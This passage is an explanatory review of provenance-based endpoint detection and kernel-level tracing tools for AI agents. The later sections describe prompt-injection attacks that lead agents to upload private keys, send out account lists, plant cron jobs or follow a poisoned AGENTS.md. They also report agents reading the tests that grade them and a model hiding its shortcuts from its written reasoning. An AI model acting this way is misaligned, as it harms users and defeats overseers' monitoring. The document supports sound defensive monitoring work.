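| Server memory per monitored machine | 10–50 MB | under 20 MB |
| Graph nodes per alarm | 10–100 | under 50 |
| Alarms per machine per day | 0.001–0.1 | under 0.1 |

Customers and vendors gave the same average limit for runtime overhead, 5.2 percent, but they disagreed about how many alarms were acceptable. The four vendors who gave a figure would accept 0.05 to 0.1 alarms per machine per day, while the four customers would accept only 0.001 to 0.02. For a company with 1,000 machines, the questionnaire's limit allows 100 alarms a day, but the managers at ByteDance and Meituan, the two customers with experience of P-EDR, would have allowed only one.

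The size of these companies may explain their answers. Eight managers said their teams or customers have a fixed number of analysts, so a company with more machines can handle fewer alarms from each one. A company with 100,000 servers would still get 100 alarms a day at the stricter rate.

### The overhead of three collectors

Dong and colleagues looked for evidence on these factors in 20 papers about P-EDR systems, published from 2017 to 2022. Only one measured how much capture slows the monitored machine, and none gave the number of alarms per machine per day. Most relied on a collector built by others. Six collectors had published overhead figures, from 3.2 percent for DTrace to 10.5 percent for PASS, all above the 3 percent limit. Linux Audit and Sysdig, two of the most widely used collectors, had no published overhead figures.

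The group therefore tested Linux Audit, Sysdig and LTTng, a Linux tracing tool. They ran seven applications, including Redis and OpenSSL, on four physical and four virtual machines. The table shows how much longer each request or task took on average.

| Application | Linux Audit | Sysdig | LTTng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx, a web server | 226% | 29% | 15% |
| Simulated mail server | 216% | 37% | 12% |
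| Redis, an in-memory database | 158% | 16% | 7% |
| Web test in the Go language | 142% | 23% | 7% |
| 7-Zip, file compression | 8% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| OpenSSL, encryption | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Django, a Python web framework | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The highest overhead was 821 percent, for Nginx with Linux Audit on a single-core virtual machine, where each request took more than nine times as long. On a 32-core virtual machine, the same combination added 11 percent. Each collector runs on one core, so it competes with the application on a small machine but can use an otherwise idle core on a large one.

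The two single-core machines raise the averages a great deal. Without them, the Nginx figures fall to 65 percent for Linux Audit, 16 percent for Sysdig and 11 percent for LTTng. These are probably more typical of a company's web servers, though they are still several times the limit. But the collectors wrote their output to memory, and sending it to a disk or over a network, as a real product must, would add overhead.

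LTTng was the fastest with the four applications that slowed down the most, and on the 32-core virtual machine it met the 3 percent limit with both Nginx and Redis. But it runs as an out-of-tree kernel module, so somebody has to port it.

Memory on the monitored machine was a smaller problem. Linux Audit used 66 MB on every machine. Sysdig reserves 8 MB for each core, so it used 38 MB on the smallest machines and 286 MB on the largest, over the 100 MB limit.

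### Three detectors and 1,000 machines

Dong and colleagues also tested the server side, which analyzes the events that a collector supplies. They ran three research detectors on their commercial EDR data, using the first three days for training and the last two for testing. HOLMES compares events with hand-written rules based on known attack techniques. ProvDetector learns what is normal and looks for unusual paths through the graph. UNICORN, developed by several members of the CamFlow group and others, condenses the whole graph into a list of numbers and checks whether the list looks unusual.

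The table converts their results for this dataset into totals for a company with 1,000 machines. The fourth row multiplies the number of alarms by the size of each graph.

| | Limit | HOLMES | ProvDetector | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server memory | 20 GB | 84 GB | 240 GB | 219 GB |
| Alarms per day | 100 | 12,100 | 56,300 | 130 |
| Nodes per alarm | 50 | 81 | 5 | 17,853 |
| Nodes to read per day | 5,000 | 980,000 | 280,000 | 2.3 million |

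UNICORN almost meets the limit for alarms, but it reports the whole graph with each one, so an analyst would have to search nearly 18,000 nodes for the attack. ProvDetector's graphs are tiny, but it produces 56,300 of them a day. Both approaches give analysts far more nodes to inspect than the engineers would accept.

If an analyst needs ten minutes per alarm, as in the quicker investigations at the company in the SherAgent study, 100 alarms a day would keep two people busy, and the alarms from HOLMES would require about 250 people. Dong and colleagues estimate that NoDoze, which ranks alarms by how unusual their history is, would reduce the alarms from HOLMES by about 84 percent, but the remaining 1,940 a day would still be too many.

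The memory problem looks easier to solve with money. ProvDetector's 240 GB is 12 times the limit but fits in one large server. A vendor with many customers would need many such servers, though, and memory use depends heavily on how much the sensor records. HOLMES used 84 MB per machine on the vendor's data and 9.6 GB on the fuller recording of DARPA's Trace machine. At that rate, 1,000 machines would need 9.6 TB of memory.

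The manager at Sangfor had already run into this problem when the company tried to detect attacks with provenance graphs for a customer with 1,200 machines. Each machine's graph needed 800 MB of memory, and the server ran out after 40 machines, at about 32 GB. Covering all 1,200 would have taken 960 GB, compared with 24 GB at the questionnaire's limit. The manager said that Sangfor could not afford this but still hoped to find a workable method.

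Dong and colleagues suggest that the monitored machines could do some of the work and send the server only suspicious events. This would save memory but, like selective capture, would give up the whole-system record.

The alarm counts are less certain than they look in the table. *NODLINK* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a paper by largely the same researchers about their own detector, appears to use the same data. It reports that HOLMES raised no alarms on the customers' machines, which is hard to reconcile with 12.1 per machine per day.

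The two papers also report different results for ProvDetector. In the NODLINK paper, ProvDetector found all seven attacks, and 11 percent of its alarms were correct. That implies about 64 alarms in two days on 300 machines, or 0.1 per machine per day. The earlier study reported 56.3. The group may have counted each suspicious path as an alarm in one paper and each connected graph in the other. If so, ProvDetector could exceed the alarm limit by a factor of 500 or roughly meet it, depending on which is counted.

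### How far to trust the answers

The managers' unanimous support for P-EDR is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers found them through contacts at the companies and all ten already knew the research on provenance well. Two worked for Peking University and Sangfor, which also employed some of the researchers, and the two vendors building P-EDR had a commercial reason to praise it. A manager who had never considered using a provenance graph might have been less enthusiastic.

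Nine of the ten organisations are Chinese, and the tenth, Trend Micro, has its headquarters in Japan. Wages affect how many alarms a company can afford to investigate, so the limits may be different in Europe or the United States, but the study can't show whether they are.

The questionnaire reached more people than the interviews but was not fully independent of them, because the managers checked its questions beforehand and passed it on to colleagues. The answer options also covered only the range the managers had given, so an engineer who would have accepted 20 percent overhead could not say so.

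A more basic difficulty is that survey respondents give up nothing by asking for low overhead. For the NODLINK paper, Li and colleagues ran Sangfor's ordinary EDR, with more than 1,000 rules, on the customers' machines. It raised about 135,700 alerts in two days, or roughly 226 per machine per day, and Sangfor's security team judged only about 2,000 to be true. The Symantec product in the RapSheet experiment had a similar rate.

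Even by the higher count, HOLMES raised about 95 percent fewer alarms than this. The comparison is unfair to ordinary EDR, because an alert about a single event is quicker to dismiss than an alarm with an 81-node graph, and many alerts may never reach an analyst. It still suggests that companies tolerate far more alarms than they say they want, though *After the Breach* (2024) cites a survey in which nearly 70 percent of organisations reported struggling with the volume of EDR alerts.

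Dong and colleagues describe most of these limits as product requirements, and none of the detectors they tested met them all. Yet four of the managers' companies were using or building P-EDR. Their products may have been better than the research systems, or the limits may have been negotiable. The study did not test those products, so either explanation is possible.

### Faster collectors

*eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) describes an eBPF collector that records 80 system calls, including every read and write.

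eAudit is fast mainly because it handles records in batches. On the group's 12-core machine, putting a record in the buffer shared by all the cores took about 0.8 microseconds, and waking the program that writes the log took 2.9. A collector that did both for every call would need 3.7 microseconds per call, or nearly four cores at a million calls per second. In eAudit, each core collects up to 100 records before writing them to the shared buffer, and the log program wakes after eight such batches. This cuts the time per call to about 0.01 microseconds, so the same load takes around 1 percent of one core.

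Batching creates a security risk because an intruder who gains control of the machine can wipe any records still in memory. The kernel part of eAudit therefore immediately passes on the most important events, such as a program starting or gaining privileges.

Sekar and colleagues found that eAudit made seven benchmarks take 18 percent longer on average. Three of these were stress tests that made system calls as fast as possible. Without them the average was 5.8 percent, above the engineers' limit of 3 percent but within the 10 percent that two of the managers would accept. The log program used 3.1 percent as much processor time as the benchmarks, but this figure excludes the slowdown of the applications.

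The same tests cast doubt on earlier overhead figures. On a simulated mail server, CamFlow's overhead roughly matched its published result, but it was losing about two-thirds of the events. The group had to slow the benchmark 16-fold before CamFlow could record everything. Sysdig lost most events on several multi-core tests, and more than 95 percent in the worst case. Linux Audit lost none in the single-threaded tests, because it slowed the programs until it could keep up.

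Dong and colleagues did not report lost events, so Sysdig's 29 percent overhead on Nginx may reflect an incomplete record. None of the managers listed completeness as a factor, and a missing event is as hard for a buyer to notice as a missed attack.

Houssel and colleagues, most of them at the telecoms company Orange, later tested eAudit independently. They put each collector on its own virtual machine and ran three demanding workloads: 50,000 web connections, 50,000 file writes and 50,000 program starts. They measured overhead as extra processor time. The table shows their main results.

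| Collector | Workload | Overhead | Events lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| eAudit | Web connections | 5.9% | none |
| eAudit | File writes | 12% | none |
| CamFlow | Web connections | 55% | about 95% |
| CamFlow | File writes | 45% | 96% |
| SPADE | Program starts | 13.4% | at least 91% |

CamFlow recorded all the program starts. But the four collectors that build a provenance graph as they record (CamFlow, SPADE, ProvBPF and ConProv) lost between 90 and 100 percent of events in most of the tests. eAudit, the only one that lost nothing, saves a stream of events and leaves other software to build the graph. Houssel and colleagues concluded that provenance capture is not yet ready for production. Few real servers sustain loads like those in the tests all day, so the losses would usually be smaller, but an attacker could create a burst of activity to hide in.

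Recording less would bring the overhead under 3 percent for some purposes. Houssel and colleagues attached an eBPF program to a single container, ignoring the rest of the machine. It added 0.45 percent to the processor time for starting programs and 0.69 percent for accepting connections, but 7.9 percent for creating files. However, each test recorded only one kind of event, and a useful provenance graph needs many kinds.

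Companies that expect to use their logs as evidence may also want proof that nobody has altered them. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, an eBPF collector that computes a cryptographic code from the log records so that an auditor can detect later changes. Each core computes the code for its own records, which avoids a queue. In the stress tests from the eAudit paper, Nitro lost almost no data, and its overhead was similar to or lower than eAudit's. A version that drops repeated events before signing them reduced the overhead by a further 34 percent on average.

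Zhao and colleagues also tested QuickLog2, an earlier tool for the same purpose that extends Linux Audit. Its overhead ranged from 15.9 to 895.1 percent, and it often crashed the test machines under heavy load. The survey by Dong and colleagues had listed an average overhead of 5.3 percent for QuickLog, the slower tool that QuickLog2 replaced. Published averages depend heavily on the load developers choose when they test their own software.

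### Newer detectors

Li and colleagues designed their detector, NODLINK, to produce both few alarms and small graphs. Every ten seconds, it looks for processes with unusual names, command lines or files. It then explores outwards from each one, prioritising suspicious nodes close by and stopping after ten nodes. It merges any of the resulting groups that overlap, and raises an alarm only if a group's total score is far above the others.

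The researchers added NODLINK to a test version of the product from Sangfor, the vendor whose earlier trial had run out of memory. In two days on more than 300 customer machines, NODLINK found all seven known attacks, and 35 percent of its alarms were correct. That is about 20 alarms, or 0.03 per machine per day, well within the limit. Only two managers had set a target for accuracy, 85 to 90 percent, and NODLINK fell far short of it, but 13 false alarms in two days would not trouble most teams.

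The graphs are still rather large. An example in the paper has about 200 nodes, four times the limit, and on the customers' machines only 14 percent of the nodes in the alarms were related to an attack. Staff found the seven attacks by checking alerts from Sangfor's ordinary EDR, so an attack that the EDR's rules missed would not count against NODLINK.

A later evaluation, *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It tested NODLINK and four other detectors on data from two commercial security services, which covered about 5,000 Windows computers and 10,000 Linux cloud servers. The team included Ding Li, who also worked on both the 2023 study and NODLINK, and researchers at Tencent.

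One test used a real attack that had installed cryptocurrency-mining software on more than 2,000 cloud servers. The group trained each detector on four days of data from one of these servers and tested it on the first day of the attack. They scored the detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen malicious item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Four of the detectors scored between 39 and 64 percent, and NODLINK scored 92 percent.

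NODLINK flagged 86 percent of the malicious processes, largely because the attackers had disguised their commands in an encoding that few normal programs use. It also flagged about 39,800 harmless processes on that one server in one day. These were runs of 321 different programs.

This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.03 alarms per machine in the Sangfor trial, because Xiao and colleagues counted every flagged process, while Li and colleagues counted complete alarms, each of which may contain many processes. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate such detectors, warns about this kind of confusion. An operator can't infer from a high detection score how often the detector will raise an alarm.

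Orthrus, another of the five, flagged on average only nine harmless items on the mining server and nine of the 31,729 malicious ones. Nine correct leads could be enough to start an investigation, but in at least one run it found none. It also missed all 16 malicious items in a second real attack, in which the intruder had been stealing information since before the monitoring began. A detector that hardly ever raises an alarm can easily stay within an alarm limit, which is why the managers also tested products on sample attacks.

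Detectors must also be trained, which adds operating work that the 2023 study did not measure. A company with 15,000 machines can't easily maintain a separate detector for each. In a controlled test on Windows, the five detectors had an average AUC of 87 percent when trained and tested on the same machine, 60 percent when trained on a different Windows machine, and 49 percent, no better than guessing, when trained on Linux.

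Xiao and colleagues also tested a machine whose normal activity changed every day. Three of the detectors flagged more than 23 percent of harmless items, although no attack was under way. Grouping similar processes and treating the most frequent kinds as harmless reduced NODLINK's rate from about 25 to 10 percent, and left an analyst with about a third as much to check. Another Windows computer in the study ran about 12,000 harmless processes in a day, and at a rate of 10 percent NODLINK would flag about 1,200 of them.

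## AgentSight and Agent-Warden: kernel-level tracing of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose and carry out actions, such as running commands and editing files. Most agents keep an application-level trace, a log of their own steps. AgentSight and Agent-Warden are research tools that add a record from the kernel. Both collect this record through eBPF, so they run on an ordinary kernel and need no changes to the agent.

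### What an agent's own log leaves out

When an agent runs the payroll script, the agent's log gets one entry with the command, the output and whether the command succeeded. The entry doesn't show that the script read salaries.csv and wrote summary.txt.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an attack on an agent that follows written instructions for checking citations. The attacker adds a line to the instructions telling the agent to first run a script called `sync_cache.sh`. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server and then performs the expected check. The agent's log contains one successful command, while a log of system calls shows `curl` opening a key file and connecting to the server.

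AgentSpy collects this kind of evidence with existing tools, either Linux Audit or the eBPF security monitor Falco. Bühler and colleagues used it to examine 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed every test in all three runs. In 16 of them the agent had also done something unrelated to the task, including six in which it had read the tests used to grade it. AgentSpy summarises a run as lists of commands, files and network hosts. These lists can show that an agent opened a key and contacted a server, but they don't link the two events.

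Another weakness is that the agent writes its own log, so an attacker who controls the agent may be able to falsify it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, found little reporting of traces that would reveal tampering.

Kernel records, by contrast, can show that a process added a job to the machine's schedule, but not whether the user asked for it. An investigator therefore needs both kinds of record and a reliable way to match them.

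### AgentSight

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to match an agent's exchanges with its model to its actions on the system, working from outside the agent. Agents normally talk to their models over an encrypted connection, so AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to the encryption library's send and receive functions and copies each request before encryption and each reply after decryption. Other probes record processes starting, files opening and network connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only the events from the agent and its descendant processes.

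AgentSight then links each reply from the model to the actions that followed, using three kinds of evidence:

- **Process lineage:** the action came from the agent or from a process descended from it.
- **Timing:** the action came soon after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

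A second language model reads the linked record and reports anything suspicious or wasteful.

In one case study, an agent had to download and build a C program. The program's README file directed it to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to another server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. In another case, AgentSight detected an agent repeating the same failed web search. In the last, it showed six coding agents delaying one another by locking shared files. These cases show that the method can work, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

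Zheng and colleagues measured an average overhead of 2.9 percent for AgentSight over three tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That is just below the 3 percent limit from the 2023 questionnaire, but they ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without. An agent's running time can vary widely on the same task. When Bühler and colleagues repeated tasks ten times, the standard deviation ranged from 7 to 85 percent of the median. They found no significant slowdown from their own monitoring, but calculated that confirming differences as small as those they saw would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition. Three runs are enough to rule out a drastic slowdown, but not to reliably distinguish an overhead of 3 percent from zero or 8 percent.

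### Mistaken and missing links

Matching commands to processes by timing and text can produce wrong links. If two agents start Python at almost the same moment, both processes fit both commands, so a tool that picks the nearest one may attribute a process to the wrong agent. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits, and labels the link as inferred. It can still link a command to the wrong process if the collector misses the real one and records a similar one.

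ExecWeave's portable collector makes such misses likely because it checks the machine only at intervals. When a process lasted about 16 milliseconds, checking every 20 milliseconds caught it in 18 of 30 trials, and checking every 500 milliseconds never did. The collector also made three test workloads take 62 to 409 percent longer. An eBPF probe runs when an event occurs, so it doesn't miss events between checks, although it can still lose records when a buffer fills.

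AgentSight also misses effects outside the agent's descendant processes. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) describes an attacker who persuades an agent to write a script and add it to the hourly jobs of cron, the standard Unix scheduler. An hour later, cron runs the script and gives the attacker remote control of the machine. AgentSight's filter discards these events because cron is not a descendant of the agent. Even without the filter, the hour's delay would put them far outside the half-second window. The files that the agent wrote are the only connection between the agent and the attack.

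### Agent-Warden's four rules

Agent-Warden follows that connection. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, place a mark on the agent's process and copy the mark under four rules:

- **Process to child:** a new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
- **Process to file:** when a marked process writes to a regular file, the file receives the mark.
- **File to reader:** when a process reads a marked file, the process receives the mark.
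- **Finished child to parent:** when a marked process ends, its parent receives the mark.

Each rule is the same calculation. If an event carries influence from *x* to *y*, and a mark is either 0 or 1, then:

```
mark(y) = mark(y) OR mark(x)
```

In a write, *x* is the process and *y* is the file; in a read, *x* is the file and *y* is the process. The calculation can turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0, so a marked process stays marked until it ends.

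Agent-Warden waits for the result of each call, so a failed write passes nothing on. It attaches a file's mark to the inode, the kernel's record of the file apart from its name, so the mark survives renaming. The eBPF code also sends each link to an ordinary program, which builds the graph.

Suppose an agent runs the payroll script, and an hour later an unrelated scheduler starts the mail program.

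| Event | Rule | Newly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | – | the agent |
| The agent starts the payroll script | process to child | the script |
| The script writes summary.txt | process to file | summary.txt |
| The script ends | finished child to parent | nothing, as the agent already has the mark |
| The scheduler starts the mail program | process to child | nothing, as the scheduler has no mark |
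| The mail program reads summary.txt | file to reader | the mail program |
| The mail program sends the summary | none | nothing, as Agent-Warden does not cover sockets |
| The mail program ends | finished child to parent | the scheduler |
| The scheduler starts a backup | process to child | the backup program |

An analyst who suspects the mail program can now trace it through summary.txt and the script to the agent, even though the agent never started it. But the backup program, which is unrelated to the agent, has the mark too.

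The false link comes from the rule for finished child processes. CamFlow can pass labels between processes and files in a similar way, but this rule also treats every marked child as having influenced its parent. Cui and colleagues chose it so that short-lived helper processes would stay connected to the agent's work. The rule may also compensate for Agent-Warden not recording pipes, through which a parent often collects its child's output.

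Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the rule creates false links when the parent does not use the child's work. If the original parent has already ended, the mark may go instead to systemd, the program that starts most services on a Linux machine. Under the published rules, every service that systemd started afterwards would then inherit the mark. They did not measure how far marks spread on a machine in ordinary use, so it is unclear how soon the marks would stop being informative.

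The marks also spread only forward from the agent. If hidden instructions in a README file misled the agent, the marks would show what it affected afterwards, but not who wrote the file.

### Agent-Warden's tests

Cui and colleagues tested two ways of storing the marks on each of two physical machines, one with a 16-core AMD processor and one with an 8-core ARM processor, both running Linux 6.8. Warden-Hash keeps the marks in a table indexed by process number, which should also work on older kernels. Warden-Local attaches them to the kernel's own records of processes and files, so the kernel deletes a mark along with its record.

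To test the rules, the researchers gave an agent a prepared task. The agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate monitoring script then started a program that read the file. Langfuse, a platform for application-level traces, recorded the agent's steps but nothing about the monitoring script, which nobody had connected to Langfuse. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each storage method on each machine. Because the researchers designed the task to produce this chain, the result shows that the software follows its rules, but not how well the rules handle an agent's unplanned behaviour.

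The speed test used a program, rather than an agent, that started processes and read, wrote and renamed files, repeating the sequence 1,000 times. The table shows the average increase and standard deviation over 90 rounds.

| Machine | Storage method | End-to-end time | System CPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Warden-Hash | 0.2% ± 1.2 | 0.6% ± 3.1 |
| AMD | Warden-Local | 1.1% ± 1.4 | 2.5% ± 3.3 |
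| ARM | Warden-Hash | 3.5% ± 0.4 | 3.7% ± 0.8 |
| ARM | Warden-Local | 3.5% ± 0.4 | 3.7% ± 0.8 |

The overhead was low for a workload made up almost entirely of events that Agent-Warden has to record. On the AMD machine, it was small compared with the variation between rounds. The ARM results varied less, and the overhead there was slightly above the security engineers' 3 percent limit. Without tracing, each round took only 1.57 seconds on the AMD machine and 8.30 seconds on the ARM machine. Cui and colleagues also don't report how many events Agent-Warden lost. This is a serious omission because earlier collectors sometimes lost most of their events under load while their overhead still looked acceptable.

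Part of the low overhead must come from recording less. Agent-Warden covers processes and regular files, but not sockets, pipes, shared memory or memory-mapped files. It has no rule that passes a mark from a program file to the process that runs it. If an agent wrote a compiled program and cron later ran it, the new process would probably start without a mark, because the kernel loads such a program by mapping it into memory.

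File marks exist only in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts or when the kernel discards an inode to free memory. In the longest delay that Cui and colleagues describe, another process read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had finished. If an attacker scheduled a job to run after the next restart, the file marks linking that job to the agent would be gone.

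### Labels for individual requests

AgentLoupe, published a month after Agent-Warden, combines the two tools' approaches. It reads the agent's model traffic as AgentSight does, but gives each new request a number. It passes that number between processes, files and sockets, and from a program file to the process that runs it.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on the cron attack, and it traced the attacker's network connection back to the request that had created the job. In their other test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

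AgentLoupe's number identifies a particular request, whereas Agent-Warden's mark only shows that some monitored agent was involved. To keep the numbers from spreading everywhere, AgentLoupe gives the agent a new number at each prompt and stores a cross-reference to the old one. Bao and colleagues say they have not yet measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

Agent-Warden also measured AgentSight again, with five runs per task. The table compares the new figures with the original ones, which came from a different machine and an older model.

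| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, repeated | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The compilation figures are probably the most reliable because a compiler does nearly the same work each time. AgentLoupe added nothing measurable to compilation with label passing off, so nearly all of the 7.7 percent overhead came from following influence through processes and files. Agent-Warden's lower figures come from a different workload and exclude sockets and model traffic, so they don't show that its method is faster.

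*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar labels to enforce rules, such as blocking an agent from committing code until the tests pass. Its reported overhead is 1.9 to 8.4 percent.

### Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) instead runs the agent inside a runtime, a layer of software from which the agent must request each file, command or connection. The runtime checks the agent's permissions and, where necessary, asks a person for approval. Before an action that affects anything outside the runtime, it saves a record of the intended action, and afterwards it adds the result. If the machine crashes in between, the runtime lists the outcome as unknown and does not repeat the action automatically.

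Agent libOS's record connects the model's request, the tool call, the permission, any human approval and the outcome. AgentSight has to infer some of these connections, and Agent-Warden records neither the model's requests nor human approvals. In 33 scripted tasks, Agent libOS carried out no unauthorised actions and kept an audit record of every action it performed.

That record is complete only for actions that pass through the runtime. If a user allows an agent to run the payroll script, Agent libOS can record the command and its result, but not each file the script opens. The mail program that later reads summary.txt runs outside the runtime, so it doesn't appear in the record. Zhang states that Agent libOS does not attempt whole-host provenance and cannot observe code that bypasses it.

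This narrower record could be more useful than a kernel graph to a company that wants to control what an agent may do, because the runtime can refuse an action or show who approved it. But developers have to build their agents to run inside that runtime, while AgentSight and Agent-Warden can observe agents that already exist. Zhang makes no claim about runtime overhead, so it is unclear whether producing the narrower record adds less overhead.

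### Availability and use

None of these papers reports routine use by an outside organisation. Most of the Agent-Warden team work at China Greatwall Technology, a computer maker, and some of the AgentLoupe team work at Ant Group, a payments company, but both papers describe experiments.

AgentSight is the easiest of these tools to try. Its package page, *agentsight 1.0.29*, from the open-source group eunomia-bpf, offers prebuilt Linux versions that a developer can install with one command. This is much simpler than replacing the kernel to run CamFlow, but the page doesn't show how many people use AgentSight or whether any company runs it continuously.

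Alibaba Cloud offers the closest thing to a commercial release. *Using AgentSight*, updated in April 2026, describes an eBPF tool of the same name for customers of the company's Linux system, and the company also includes it in an edition of that system made for AI agents. Alibaba employees worked on ActPlane with three of the four original AgentSight developers, but it is unclear whether the commercial tool shares any code with the research one.

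Its main purpose also seems to be different. Alibaba Cloud's *Agent observation* describes an eBPF service that mainly records how many tokens each session uses. Tokens are the units of text by which model providers usually charge. The service is available to customers in mainland China and Hong Kong, and it deletes stored data after seven days. A company could run it on every server to control spending on models and still not keep a provenance graph.

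## Whether agent oversight changes the case for adoption

In 2019 Pasquier and colleagues listed uses that might persuade organisations to adopt provenance, including debugging, intrusion detection and data-protection compliance, but not AI agents. They knew that eBay already used similar graphs to find the causes of slow services. Agents could supply the missing application only if companies often asked about their agents' actions and got better answers from a provenance graph than from the cheaper records they already keep.

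Suppose a payroll clerk asks an agent to correct one employee's hourly rate. The agent edits salaries.csv, installs a package that the payroll script needs and runs the script. It also changes the rate in the company's online personnel system. The table compares the tool log that an agent framework might keep with a kernel provenance graph of processes, files and sockets.

| What happened | Tool log | Provenance graph |
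|---|---|---|
| The clerk asked for one correction | her request | nothing |
| The agent edited salaries.csv | the edit, often with the new text | a write to the file |
| The package's installer added a line to the shell's start-up file | the install command | a write to the start-up file |
| The payroll script rewrote summary.txt | the command that ran the script | a write by the script |
| The agent changed the rate in the personnel system | the request and the reply | an encrypted connection |
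| An hour later, a scheduler started the mail program, which sent the summary | nothing | a path from the agent to the socket |

### Reasons to record agents in the kernel

Agents start many processes that no person watches. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, examines coding agents on its customers' Windows computers. The agents install software, automate browsers and try another approach when something fails. Some of this activity looks the same as an intruder's to the company's detection software. An analyst who gets an alarm needs to know whether an agent caused it and whether anyone had asked the agent to take that action.

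Build servers and scheduled jobs already start thousands of unwatched processes, and the people who run those machines have rarely wanted a provenance graph. But someone wrote the steps of a build beforehand, so an investigator can read them. Chris Corde, chief product officer of the security vendor SentinelOne, says in *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'* (Alspach, 2026) that reviewing an agent's instructions is not enough because agents behave differently every time. This is a good reason to record what each agent did, but a weaker reason to record every file read, because a process tree is often enough to show that an agent started a suspicious program.

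The need to undo an agent's work is a better argument for the full graph. If the clerk learns the next day that the agent entered the wrong rate, restoring salaries.csv will not fix the summary or the shell's start-up file, and somebody has already received the email. She can find all of these by following the graph forward from the agent. The tool log would lead her to the first file and perhaps the second. Pasquier and colleagues had suggested a similar use of provenance, which was to work out how far a data leak had spread, in time for the breach notice that the GDPR requires.

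A company could instead restore the whole disk from a snapshot taken before the session. This needs no graph, and it brings back the old contents of the files, which a graph doesn't store. But it also removes everything the clerk has done since. The graph is therefore most useful where people and agents share a machine and a mistake is discovered late. False dependencies also do the most harm there. If the clerk opened the new summary in a spreadsheet program and then saved ten unrelated files, all ten would appear to depend on the agent.

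Agents can also give an incomplete account of their own work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for taking shortcuts. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which found that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent while related vocabulary became 61 percent less frequent. If those signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

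The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so its figures don't estimate how often agents in everyday use conceal things. They do show that someone overseeing an agent shouldn't rely on its explanations. That doesn't mean the overseer needs a kernel record, because an agent framework can log each command regardless of what the model writes about it. A kernel record also wouldn't reveal most shortcuts. A program that calculates the right answer and one with the answer typed in can read and write the same files, so their graphs look the same. The exception is a shortcut that involves an unusual file, such as the tests that will grade the work.

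The kernel record has a clearer advantage when the agent framework may be compromised. Cui and colleagues designed Agent-Warden for this case, treating the framework as untrusted and assuming that the attacker has not gained control of the kernel. An agent with administrator rights could break that assumption, or it could stop the collector, as attackers did to SPADE in DARPA's exercises.

Selective capture is more practical for agent sessions than for break-ins because an agent session has a known starting process. At the 2,000 graph elements per second assumed for CamFlow, two hours of agent work would produce 14.4 million elements, compared with 173 million for a full day of whole-system capture. The compressed size would fall from 5.5 GB to about 460 MB.

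Even that is more than four times the highest daily limit that any manager gave in the 2023 study, which was 100 MB per machine. On a developer's machine where agents work all day, most of the saving would disappear. A collector that only follows the agent forward also omits the history of what the agent read, so an analyst could not find out who had planted a malicious instruction in a file the week before.

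### Reasons to rely on something else

Much office work now happens in online services, where a collector on the employee's computer cannot record it. The local graph ends at the connection to the personnel system. That system's audit log probably has the old rate, the new rate and the time of the change, which is most of what the clerk would want to know. Joining the two records is hard when they belong to different organisations. In 2019, Pasquier and colleagues listed this as an unsolved problem because the organisations would have to interpret each other's records, trust them and keep them available for years.

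However, the service's log may record the agent's rate change as the clerk's own, because agents often act with the full permissions of the people they work for (CrowdStrike, 2026). A record on her computer could show that the connection came from the agent, but this does not require a provenance graph, since an ordinary EDR sensor already records which process opened a connection.

Agent frameworks also keep records that are more meaningful to a reader than kernel events, and these can form a provenance graph too. Wang and colleagues define an agent's execution provenance as a graph of items such as requests, retrieved documents, tool calls and stored memories, connected by their relations. They separate evidence that supports a decision from anything that merely influenced it. If an agent acts on a false memory, the memory caused the action but did not justify it. A kernel graph cannot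 show this distinction. In 2019, Pasquier and colleagues considered the lack of information about what events mean to the application the greatest problem with system-level provenance.

How much the framework misses depends mainly on the agent's tools. If a payroll agent can only look up an employee and change a pay rate, the tool log will contain nearly everything it did. If an agent can use a general command line, each log entry may stand for a program that changes dozens of files. The argument for kernel capture is therefore much stronger for coding agents than for agents that answer customers' questions or fill in forms.

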